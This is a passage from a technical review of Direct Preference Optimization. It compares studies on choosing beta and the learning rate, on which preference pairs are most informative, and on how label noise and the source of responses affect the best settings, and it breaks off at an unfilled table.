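The ratio of learning rate to beta is a better guide than beta alone to how far training will move the model, since a higher learning rate and a lower beta both move it further. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against this ratio, the curves for the 3B and 8B Llama models had similar shapes, with small sideways shifts. Of the two Qwen models in the table, the smaller did best with twice the beta of the larger, but also with a learning rate 1.7 times as high, so their best ratios are nearly equal. Across all six settings, though, the best ratio varies by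 a factor of 67, which is more than the best beta varies. The ratio may still help in transferring settings between similar models on the same data.

In the joint sweep, the best learning rate was at the edge of the grid in four of the six settings. It was the highest value tested for both Llama models on UltraFeedback, and the lowest for Mistral and the larger Qwen model. A wider grid might have included a better learning rate, which might have changed the best beta.

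This matters when researchers compare an adaptive scheme with a static beta. If the shared learning rate is too low for the static run, a scheme that lowers beta on average may perform better only because it lets the model move further from the reference model. The static run might have made the same gain with a lower beta or a higher learning rate.

### Smaller sweeps around the default

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) varied beta over a narrower range, with the learning rate fixed, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They used DPO to train models that judge answers to legal questions. A good answer must stick to the documents provided, or decline if they are insufficient. The score is the share of test pairs for which the trained model gives the better answer a higher probability. For the beta sweep, the test pairs came from a general benchmark rather than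 a legal one.

In *DIFFCOT*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise earlier steps of a mathematical argument while writing the next one, applying the DPO loss to short runs of steps. They tested how beta affected results on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and on the second-hardest level (level 4) of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the smallest model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label served as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

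The table gives accuracy in per cent at each beta:

| Experiment | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franzone and colleagues: Ministral-8B, judging answers | 70.1 | 71.8 | 73.7 | – | 72.9 | – |
| Cao and colleagues: Llama3-8B, SVAMP | – | 75.0 | 76.9 | 76.5 | 74.7 | – |
| Cao and colleagues: Llama3-8B, MATH level 4 | – | 8.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | – |
| Cao and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | – | 87.2 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 88.8 | – |
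| Cao and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, MATH level 4 | – | 22.1 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 22.9 | – |
| Feng and Yang: GPT-2, paraphrase detection | – | – | 89.72 | – | 89.75 | 89.69 |

In the legal study, a twentyfold change in beta moved accuracy by 3.6 points. Franzone and colleagues attribute the drop at a beta of 0.01 to the model forgetting how to follow instructions. But the gap is about 13 of the 373 test pairs, each setting was trained only once, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.5 points. Comparisons between settings are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because all settings share the same test pairs. Beta mattered about as much as two other ordinary training settings, since changing only the learning rate moved accuracy by 4.3 points and changing only the number of passes moved it by 3.9.

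Cao and colleagues describe their results as stable, which is fair. The largest difference is 3 points on a test of at most 300 questions, or no more than nine answers. A beta of 0.1 came out best in all four comparisons, which is some evidence for it, but the design may favour that value. Cao and colleagues use 0.1 as their default and a different learning rate for each model on MATH, so they may well have chosen those rates with beta at 0.1. The beta sweep in the legal study clearly favours 0.1, because it uses the learning rate that scored best at that value. A beta of 0.01 might have done better with a lower learning rate, as it did for Deng and colleagues.

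For GPT-2, beta made almost no difference. Accuracy varied by only 0.06 points across the sweep, while a separate DPO run with the same beta and learning rate as the sweep's best run reached 90.05%, or 0.3 points higher. Beta had little room to affect accuracy on this task because the model had already reached 89.87% through ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy depends only on which of two labels the model ranks higher, not on the margin. The loss that Feng and Yang give also has no reference model, so beta doesn't penalize departing from one. This result therefore has little bearing on models that write long answers.

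None of the sweeps in this table goes below 0.01, although the best values on UltraFeedback in the joint sweep were between 0.003 and 0.01. A rough comparison suggests this range may be worth searching. Deng and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 base model on all of UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned 8B model started at a similar 10.3% and reached 26.8%. The two runs also differ in the version of Llama, the earlier fine-tuning data, the learning rate and the number of passes, so the 9.5-point gap can't be attributed to beta alone.

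Even so, the gap is large compared with the differences between well-tuned losses. In the joint sweep at 8B, the four losses that compare the two responses directly, including DPO, scored between 26.8% and 28.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many reported advantages over DPO disappear once every method is properly tuned. Poor tuning can greatly worsen a method's results. ASFT, another loss in the comparison, originally had no beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Adding beta and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summarisation by 43.4 points.

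### The same beta on different pairs

Each of these sweeps holds its preference pairs fixed. The joint sweep covers several datasets, but they also differ in task, typical response length and label source. The 3B Llama model did best with a beta of 0.05 on Reddit TL;DR and 0.01 on UltraFeedback, but the effect of data quality can't be separated from the effects of these other differences. The three models trained on UltraFeedback allow a cleaner comparison, but only between base models. Their best betas differ by a factor of about three.

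The effect of a low beta may depend on the pairs themselves. Deng and colleagues saw Llama-3-8B-Instruct break down at a beta of 0.01 when they trained it on UltraFeedback pairs that contained answers written by other models. When they trained the same model at the same beta on pairs of its own answers, the low beta helped, and 3,000 selected pairs gave about the same performance as the full dataset, which is 20 times larger. The method of selecting pairs also differed, so this is not a controlled test of data quality.

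## Which preference pairs teach a model most

Schemes that adapt beta usually start by estimating how informative each pair is, but "informative" has no agreed meaning. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the most direct definition, which is that the best pairs are those that most improve the finished model under a fixed labelling budget. Nobody can measure this for each pair in advance, so researchers rely on substitutes, which often give conflicting results.

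### Four measures of a pair

The implicit reward margin measures how strongly a DPO-trained model favors the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to its reference model. Researchers often compute it with a separate model already trained on preferences, because every margin is zero before training starts. The resulting margins reflect that model's weaknesses, and they tend to be larger for long responses because they are summed over tokens.

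The explicit reward margin comes from a separate reward model, so it is unreliable when the pairs differ from that model's training data. Deng and colleagues found that implicit and explicit margins were only weakly correlated on all the datasets they examined. Some pairs with large implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones. Implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes were very similar, but that may only mean the two models make the same errors.

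Annotator confidence is the share of raters who agree, or the difference between the ratings they give the two answers. Agreement measures label noise most directly, but most pairs have only one label. Ratings from a language model also reflect that model's biases. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 6, with its own answer always last in the list. They relaxed the required score gap for pairs in which GPT-4o's answer lost, because the model tends to rate its own answers highly.

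Semantic difference is how much the two responses differ in content. Deng and colleagues approximate it by scoring how much the prompt helps a model predict each response, then subtracting one score from the other. However, two unrelated answers can have the same score, and a single wrong digit can make a solution wrong while barely changing the text. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that the crucial comparisons in reasoning are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses.

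With any of these measures, a small gap can mean that the responses have a subtle but real difference or that the label is nearly random. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the majority's choice before any labels are collected. If raters split 90 to 10, one label provides 0.53 bits of information about which response the majority prefers. If they split 60 to 40, it provides 0.03 bits, about one-eighteenth as much. A model might need more training to learn a subtle difference, but more training on nearly random labels would mostly teach it noise.

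### The case for small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that pairs with small implicit margins teach the most. They computed the margins with a Llama 3 8B model before and after preference training, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They used these pairs to train a different 8B model with DPO. The table gives its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

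| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the small-margin pairs gave a higher win rate than training on random ones on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Training on a random tenth of the pairs had raised the win rate by 14 to 17 points, from 2.6%.

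Qi and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for their choice. The first is that, among pairs with margins of zero or more, the saturation factor is highest at zero, so small-margin pairs produce the largest gradients. But these margins come from the model that selects the pairs, not the one that trains on them. In the model about to be trained, all pairs start with the same saturation factor, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) and Tsai and colleagues both note. The second argument is that the model's prediction is most uncertain when the margin is zero, so the label should be most informative there. This holds if the model is uncertain because it has something to learn, but not if raters are evenly split.

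Qi and colleagues rank margins by signed value, starting with the most negative, so their selection also goes beyond close calls. If at least a tenth of a dataset has negative margins, the selecting model scores the rejected response higher in every selected pair. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled.

Another of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained explicit reward models on different shares of SHP and measured how often each model scored the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest-margin 5% of pairs, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, and 70.1% with the full dataset. A shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the drop at 5%, since that share is still about 19,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on only 7,700 selected Skywork pairs reached 75.9%. Wrong labels may be concentrated at the very bottom of the ranking.

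The benefit also depended on the skill tested. On Skywork, the reward model trained on small-margin pairs scored 77.9% on difficult chat comparisons, compared with 64.3% for one trained on random pairs. On reasoning it scored 61.4%, slightly below the 63.4% from random pairs and far below the 83.5% from the full dataset.

### The case for large gaps

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, controlled the gap by constructing their own pairs. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they took the highest and lowest scorers, plus the answers closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven positions give 21 pairings, and they trained a separate model on each.

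Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer scored two below. This was about 3 points higher than with the usual method of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With the same chosen answer but a rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%.

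Pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. In practice, they use the worst of five random answers as the rejected answer and the best of the full sample as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but with normally distributed rewards it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding both near-ties and extremes.

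Deng and colleagues also favour large gaps, but select pairs with them from existing datasets. They assume that the label depends on the true reward difference plus random error. The error reverses some labels and so weakens the preferences the model learns. Pairs with a large observed gap are less likely to have reversed labels. Selecting these pairs also exaggerates the apparent preference, which partly offsets the weakening.

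Because each kind of margin has its own errors, their selection method, BeeS, combines them. It clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which serves as a rough probability that the label is correct. For one explicit and one implicit margin, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two values of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. A pair therefore ranks highly only if neither source strongly contradicts the label. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors.

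To test the measures, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. The table gives win rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Pairs selected | Reddit TL;DR | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
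| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Semantic difference near zero | 41.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Combined measure (BeeS) | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with reward margins near zero did worse than randomly selected pairs in all six comparisons. Pairs with large margins did better than random in only four, so neither type of margin was reliable alone. On TL;DR, combining the two types beat the better single one by 17 points, which suggests that each filtered out bad pairs that the other missed.

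Training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave the worst results in each group, although the training loss on these pairs fell about as fast as on those with the most positive margins. A model can evidently learn a reversed preference as easily as a correct one, so a fast drop in training loss doesn't show that a pair is good.

In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical argument for large gaps, but it is weaker evidence. They derive an upper limit on the size of DPO's gradient during training and argue that the limit falls faster when training favours pairs with large, consistent differences in reward and model probability. Their theorem covers only sampling such pairs less often than average, so it would have to be extended to sampling them more often. A small gradient also doesn't imply a better model, because saturation alone can produce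 it.

### The quality of the chosen response

When the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses is larger, the chosen response is often better too, so an apparent benefit of the gap may come from the better response. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by building UltraFeedback subsets with controlled reward-model scores. They trained an 8B Llama model on each subset and averaged three runs per result.

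In Pan and colleagues' experiments, raising the chosen responses' average reward score added 2.3 to 4 points to the length-controlled win rate per unit of reward, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected scores added less than 1. With the average gap held near 3.5, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. When the chosen responses stayed identical and only the rejected ones changed, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

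Their theory describes the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. For a given prompt,

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. Once the distributions differ enough, making the rejected responses worse may change little, because it mostly affects the ratio for answers that are rare among the chosen responses.

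Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask instead which rejected responses would lead DPO to a desired target model $\pi^*$. Assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model, they derive

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

This is equivalent to Pan and colleagues' formula with $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, solved for $\pi_l$. The ideal rejected responses are plausible under the reference model but less likely under the target model. Won and colleagues present this as resolving the dispute over whether paired responses should be similar or contrasting, since neither is a goal in itself.

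If the target is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, beta cancels and the ideal distribution of rejected responses is $\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(-r(y))$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one should make up 27% of the rejected responses and the worse one 73%, so always rejecting the worse answer would exaggerate the preference.

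The formula also suggests why an intermediate gap might work best. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the ideal rejected responses have an average reward $s$ standard deviations below the mean. For $s = 2$, that is two standard deviations below the mean, the position Xiao and colleagues found best. The match may be a coincidence, because their chosen answers came from the top of the reward range and their reward model's scale may not match the Bradley-Terry scale.

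### Why the studies disagree

Label noise can make small-gap pairs look uninformative even if close comparisons are useful in principle. Xiao and colleagues labeled pairs using the reward model's ranking, which is least reliable when two scores are close. Their poor result for small gaps therefore reflects both the similarity of the answers and more frequent labeling errors.

To test whether difficult pairs are mostly mislabelled, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss. This improved results only marginally, so most of the labels were probably not wrong. But the test can't rule out that many were close to random, because reversing a random label leaves it random. The same study found that difficult pairs help larger models more, so part of the disagreement may also reflect the model's ability.

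The source of the responses may explain why the gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered much more in Xiao and colleagues' study than in Pan and colleagues'. With the chosen answer at the same reward position, moving the rejected one further away added 13.6 points in Xiao and colleagues' study, while the comparable gain in Pan and colleagues' was at most 1.4. Pan and colleagues used answers largely from other models, so the model they trained could improve by imitating the chosen ones. In a related test, they kept the chosen responses fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the model in training. DPO then reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Xiao and colleagues' model learned only from its own answers, so it had less to imitate and probably learned more from the contrast between chosen and rejected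 answers.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the starting model matters too. They trained two 8B Llama 3 models, the finished chat version and a base model with only basic fine-tuning, on 6,000 pairs of answers written by the chat version. For the chat model, pairs with small semantic differences gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.0%, close to the combined measure's 36.4% and above the 31.5% from random pairs. For the base model, pairs with small semantic differences gave 11.1%, compared with 21.7% for the combined measure and 11.6% for random pairs. The chat model may have been able to learn from finer distinctions, or it may have benefited from seeing its own answers.

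The **amount of data** often changes along with the gap. Tsai and colleagues studied Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice repeats three steps: sampling answers from the current model, rating them and training on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. They varied the minimum rating difference for a pair, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and keeping beta at 0.1:

| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
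|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1 |

The win rate varied by at most 2.4 points, and each setting had only one run, so the differences may be noise. Wider gaps may have helped about as much as having fewer pairs hurt, or neither may matter much in this range. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the largest set would help separate these explanations. The chosen responses' average rating stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so the similar win rates also fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

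The other selection studies differed in how much the amount of data mattered. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, a random tenth of the pairs did about as well as the full dataset, so careful selection could add little. When Deng and colleagues trained their base 8B model on UltraFeedback, a random tenth gave 12.3% and the full dataset 17.3%, so choosing the right tenth could matter more. Random selection can be a strong baseline, as the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests. That study compares random selection with uncertainty-based selection under equal labelling budgets, on pairs that the model generates during training.

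These differences don't fully explain why Qi and colleagues gained from the lowest implicit margins on UltraFeedback while Deng and colleagues found the most negative ones harmful. One possible reason is that they computed the margins with different models. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a negative margin meant a pair conflicted with the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model with broader preference training, so when it disagreed with a label, the cause may more often have been a difference in taste than a wrong label. Deng and colleagues also selected a smaller, and therefore more extreme, share of the pairs. Swapping the two models while keeping the number of selected pairs fixed would test which difference matters.

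## How the best beta depends on the preference data

The claim that different preference pairs need different values of beta rests largely on one experiment. Wu and colleagues trained the same models on a low-gap and a high-gap version of a dataset. Of the beta values they tested, the one that worked best on one version worked worst on the other. This result is the main motivation for β-DPO, their method of adjusting beta for each batch.

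### The low-gap and high-gap experiment

The low-gap dataset was Anthropic HH, and the high-gap version took its rejected responses from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. A third, mixed-gap dataset contained equal parts of both. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one pass over the pairs, at a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 judged the answers.

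On low-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4B model's win rate from about 42% to 33%. On high-gap pairs, the same increase helped. Fan, Wu, Du and Chen reprint the win rates in *ξ-DPO*, where the first figure appears as 43%:

| Dataset | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

Wu and colleagues regard close pairs as more informative, so they expect a low beta, which allows larger updates, to improve the model on low-gap data. But they suggest that a low beta leads to overfitting on high-gap data. They take the less regular results on the mixed dataset as a sign that beta should adapt during training, though those results don't rule out a fixed value between the extremes.

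At a beta of 0.5, the two datasets produce nearly the same win rate, probably because both models stay close to the reference model. At 0.1, the win rates are 36 points apart. Moving further from the reference seems to have helped the model trained on one dataset and badly hurt the model trained on the other.

A win rate of 7% looks more like a breakdown than a poorly chosen trade-off. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop, which prevented Deng and colleagues' milder breakdown, might also have rescued the high-gap run at 0.1. (Beta's effect on the size of updates matters less here than in Kruzhilov's SGD runs, because Wu and colleagues used Adam.)

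Both best values are at the edge of the tested range, so the experiment shows which way the best beta shifts but doesn't locate either optimum. In a later comparison by the same group on unmodified HH, Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 55.4% at a beta of 0.15 and 54.4% at 0.1. That difference may be noise, but it gives no reason to expect further gains below 0.1.

### Gap size and source change together

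The high-gap and low-gap datasets differ in where their responses come from, as well as in the size of the gap. Wu and colleagues infer that HH pairs are similar because both responses come from the same model. In the high-gap dataset, every chosen response comes from HH and every rejected one from Pythia. A model can therefore reduce the loss on every pair by learning to recognise Pythia's style, without learning what makes an answer helpful.

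The high-gap dataset's labels are probably also more reliable than HH's. HH's labels are human judgments between similar responses, and some of them are wrong. In the high-gap dataset, the label records which source wrote the response, so it is wrong only when Pythia wrote the better one. If the high-gap labels are cleaner, then the cleaner dataset needed the higher beta, contrary to the usual advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends 0.2 for noisy data and reserves 0.01 for extremely clean data.

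Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum shows how a difference between sources could raise the best beta. The table gives its multiplier, $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, for two cases:

| How much likelier the response is among chosen than rejected responses | Multiplier at β = 0.1 | Multiplier at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1,024 | 4 |

When the distributions of chosen and rejected responses are close, a beta of 0.1 produces moderate changes. When they differ consistently, the same beta greatly exaggerates the difference, whether it reflects quality or only style. The 2.8B model may be an extreme case, because the model that wrote its rejected responses was probably very similar to its reference model. If those two models were identical, a beta of 1 would make the optimum exactly the distribution of chosen responses, and any lower beta would overshoot it.

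Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, provide direct evidence that the source of each response matters. They built several sets of pairs from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used them to train, among others, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval started at 14.2%:

| Source of the two responses | How the chosen response was selected | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
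| Both from the model itself | Reward model | 22.8% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma's | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in their labels. Always choosing Gemma's response, which resembles the design of the high-gap dataset, left the model worse than before training. Huang and Goyal found that models trained this way picked up stylistic habits that distinguish the two sources, such as using more emojis. But the reward model had scored Mistral's response higher in roughly 30% of the pairs, so this rule also introduced many doubtful labels and halved the average reward margin. The comparison shows that always taking the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from the other can do harm, but it doesn't show how much this changes the best beta.

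A cleaner version of the 2024 experiment would take both responses from one model, vary the gap between them, and tune beta and the learning rate for each gap. Pan and colleagues' subsets would be a reasonable starting point because some of them keep the chosen responses fixed while the gap changes.

### A worse starting model needs a lower beta

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the best beta for ordinary DPO falls as the data get noisier, which looks like the opposite of the β-DPO paper's conclusion. The two papers share eight authors, and the former has one more. It also introduces Dr. DPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs that are probably mislabelled.

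The Dr. DPO paper distinguishes two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise means poor individual responses, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise means wrong labels, where the worse of two responses is marked as chosen. In the paper's experiments on pointwise noise, the poor responses were used only in the fine-tuning that produces the reference model, and the preference pairs for DPO stayed the same.

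Their theory replaces the KL penalty with a limit. The model maximises expected reward, but its KL divergence from the reference may not exceed a radius $\eta$. Beta then becomes the price of divergence at which the model goes exactly as far as the limit allows:

$$\beta^*(\eta) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the reward across the reference model's responses. With a variance of 1, a radius of 2 gives a beta of 0.5 and a radius of 50 gives 0.1. The radius $\eta$ is easier to understand as a search range, because the model is optimised for the highest reward within it. The paper describes this as robust optimisation, but that term usually means protecting against the worst case within a radius.

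The formula comes from choosing beta to minimise

$$\beta\eta + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

When beta is large compared with the spread of rewards, the second term is approximately the mean reward plus $\mathrm{Var}[r]/(2\beta)$. Setting the derivative with respect to beta to zero gives the square root. The result is exact if rewards are normally distributed and otherwise accurate only when the radius is small. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a beta of 0.5, while the exact answer is about 0.34.

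Noise doesn't appear in the formula. The Dr. DPO paper argues that a noisier reference model is further from a good one, so the search needs a larger $\eta$ and therefore a smaller beta. That is plausible, but noise can also increase the numerator, because a reference model that produces a mixture of good and poor answers has more variable rewards. This would push beta up. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether noise raises or lowers the best beta overall.

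In the first experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from IMDB data, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The team contaminated the fine-tuning data with low-quality text from the original GPT-2-large. When all the fine-tuning data came from that model, a beta of 0.01 gave better results than 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, the model fine-tuned on clean data earned more reward at the same KL divergence, but this advantage disappeared once the divergence passed about 10, so a model can apparently overcome a poor start if it moves far enough from it.

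The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic HH. The team replaced some of the chosen responses in the fine-tuning data with the corresponding rejected ones, so the reference model learned to imitate answers that raters had disliked. As the share of rejected responses rose, the beta with the highest win rate fell.

A lower beta lets DPO correct a larger error in the reference model. With 90% agreement among raters, DPO's target is to raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by 4.4 at a beta of 0.5, and by 22 at 0.1. Suppose a badly fine-tuned reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one. A model trained to these targets would still favour the rejected response by 5.6 at a beta of 0.5, but would favour the chosen response by 12 at 0.1.

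Worse data can therefore require either a higher or a lower beta. Wu and colleagues made the pairs worse but kept the same starting model, so moving the model further in the direction of the pairs did more damage. The Dr. DPO team used a worse starting model with the same pairs, which left the model further to go in a direction that was still useful. The practitioners' guide accounts for both factors, recommending a beta of 0.01 only when the data are extremely clean and the model also needs a large shift, and 0.2 when the data are noisy or the model is already close to the desired behaviour.

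A poor reference model and poor preference pairs often occur together, because developers commonly use the chosen responses for the initial fine-tuning as well. Poor chosen responses then damage both the model and the pairs, and the two kinds of damage push the best beta in opposite directions. Knowing only that a dataset is low-quality therefore isn't enough to determine whether beta should go up or down.

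### Flipped labels are a different problem

To study pairwise noise, the Dr. DPO team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With beta at 0.1, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate on Anthropic HH from 54.4% to 49.0% and the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly from 63.6% to 55.2%. On IMDB, lowering beta did not restore a model trained with 40% flipped labels to the performance of one trained on clean labels.

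Raising beta doesn't reliably help when preference labels are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that a stronger KL penalty generally failed to offset the noise and made results worse in some of the tests on Reddit TL;DR.

No single beta can undo random label flips, even with many ratings of each pair, because the required correction depends on how strongly raters agree. If 90% of raters prefer a response and 40% of labels then flip, the observed share falls to 58% and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.32. Dividing beta by 6.8 would restore that pair's original target margin, but the divisor would have to be 5.1 for a pair with 60% agreement and 11.6 for one with 99%. With one label per pair, a lower beta also lets the model move further in the direction of a flipped label.

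Errors in a reward model may be different, because they are more likely to be systematic. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested different values of beta in PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, where beta directly multiplies the KL penalty. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance held up better at low values, and the best result was higher and came at a smaller beta. This supports staying closer to the reference model when the training signal is less reliable.

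The best beta in that study also depended on the test. AlpacaEval scores were highest at the lowest beta, even where other abilities got worse. This is probably because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. A sweep that measures only GPT-4 win rate, as Wu and colleagues' did, could miss such losses.

### ξ-DPO's threshold

Fan and colleagues try to avoid choosing beta at all. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Their method, ξ-DPO, uses the ratio

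$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both log-probabilities by a beta would leave $m$ unchanged. Training pushes $m$ towards a target $\xi$ for every pair, and pairs beyond the target have almost no further influence. To set the target, Fan and colleagues calculate $m$ for all pairs with the initial model and take a high percentile: the 95th for datasets they call low-gap and the 99.9th for those they call high-gap.

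Using the wrong percentile can be costly. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and dataset | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, low-gap | 57.5% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, high-gap | 29.3% | 33.2% |

On the low-gap dataset, the higher target made the model repeat itself. This confirms that a setting which suits one dataset can ruin training on another. However, Fan and colleagues label the datasets "low-gap" and "high-gap" according to the reward model that ranked the responses, without measuring the gaps themselves. They reason that a stronger reward model can distinguish closer answers.

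The initial ratios in their two Llama 3 datasets are almost the same, with a 95th percentile of 0.35 in the low-gap dataset and 0.33 in the high-gap one. Yet Llama 3 reached 47.1% with the 99.9th percentile on the high-gap dataset and only 19.2% on the low-gap one. The distribution used to set $\xi$ can't explain that difference, but the quality or reliability of the rankings might.

Fan and colleagues also recommend adjusting in the opposite direction from Wu and colleagues. A larger $\xi$ keeps well-separated pairs active for longer and requires more separation, whereas a higher beta makes such pairs lose influence sooner. Fan and colleagues attribute the 2024 result to this loss of influence, which on high-gap data concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. For their own method, however, they recommend keeping more of the well-separated pairs in high-gap data, arguing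 that these help to correct the wrongly ranked ones. Both groups conclude that the best setting depends on the data, but they define the gap differently.

### The missing repeat on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models. The closest is a test by Fan and colleagues, who trained Pythia-2.8B on low-gap and high-gap data with SimPO. This loss needs no reference model, and asks for $\beta(a_w - a_l)$ to exceed a margin $\gamma$. They fixed beta at 2 for low-gap data and 10 for high-gap data, following Wu and colleagues' finding instead of testing it, and varied only $\gamma$:

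| Dataset | β | Win rate at γ = 6 | Win rate at γ = 3 | Win rate at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
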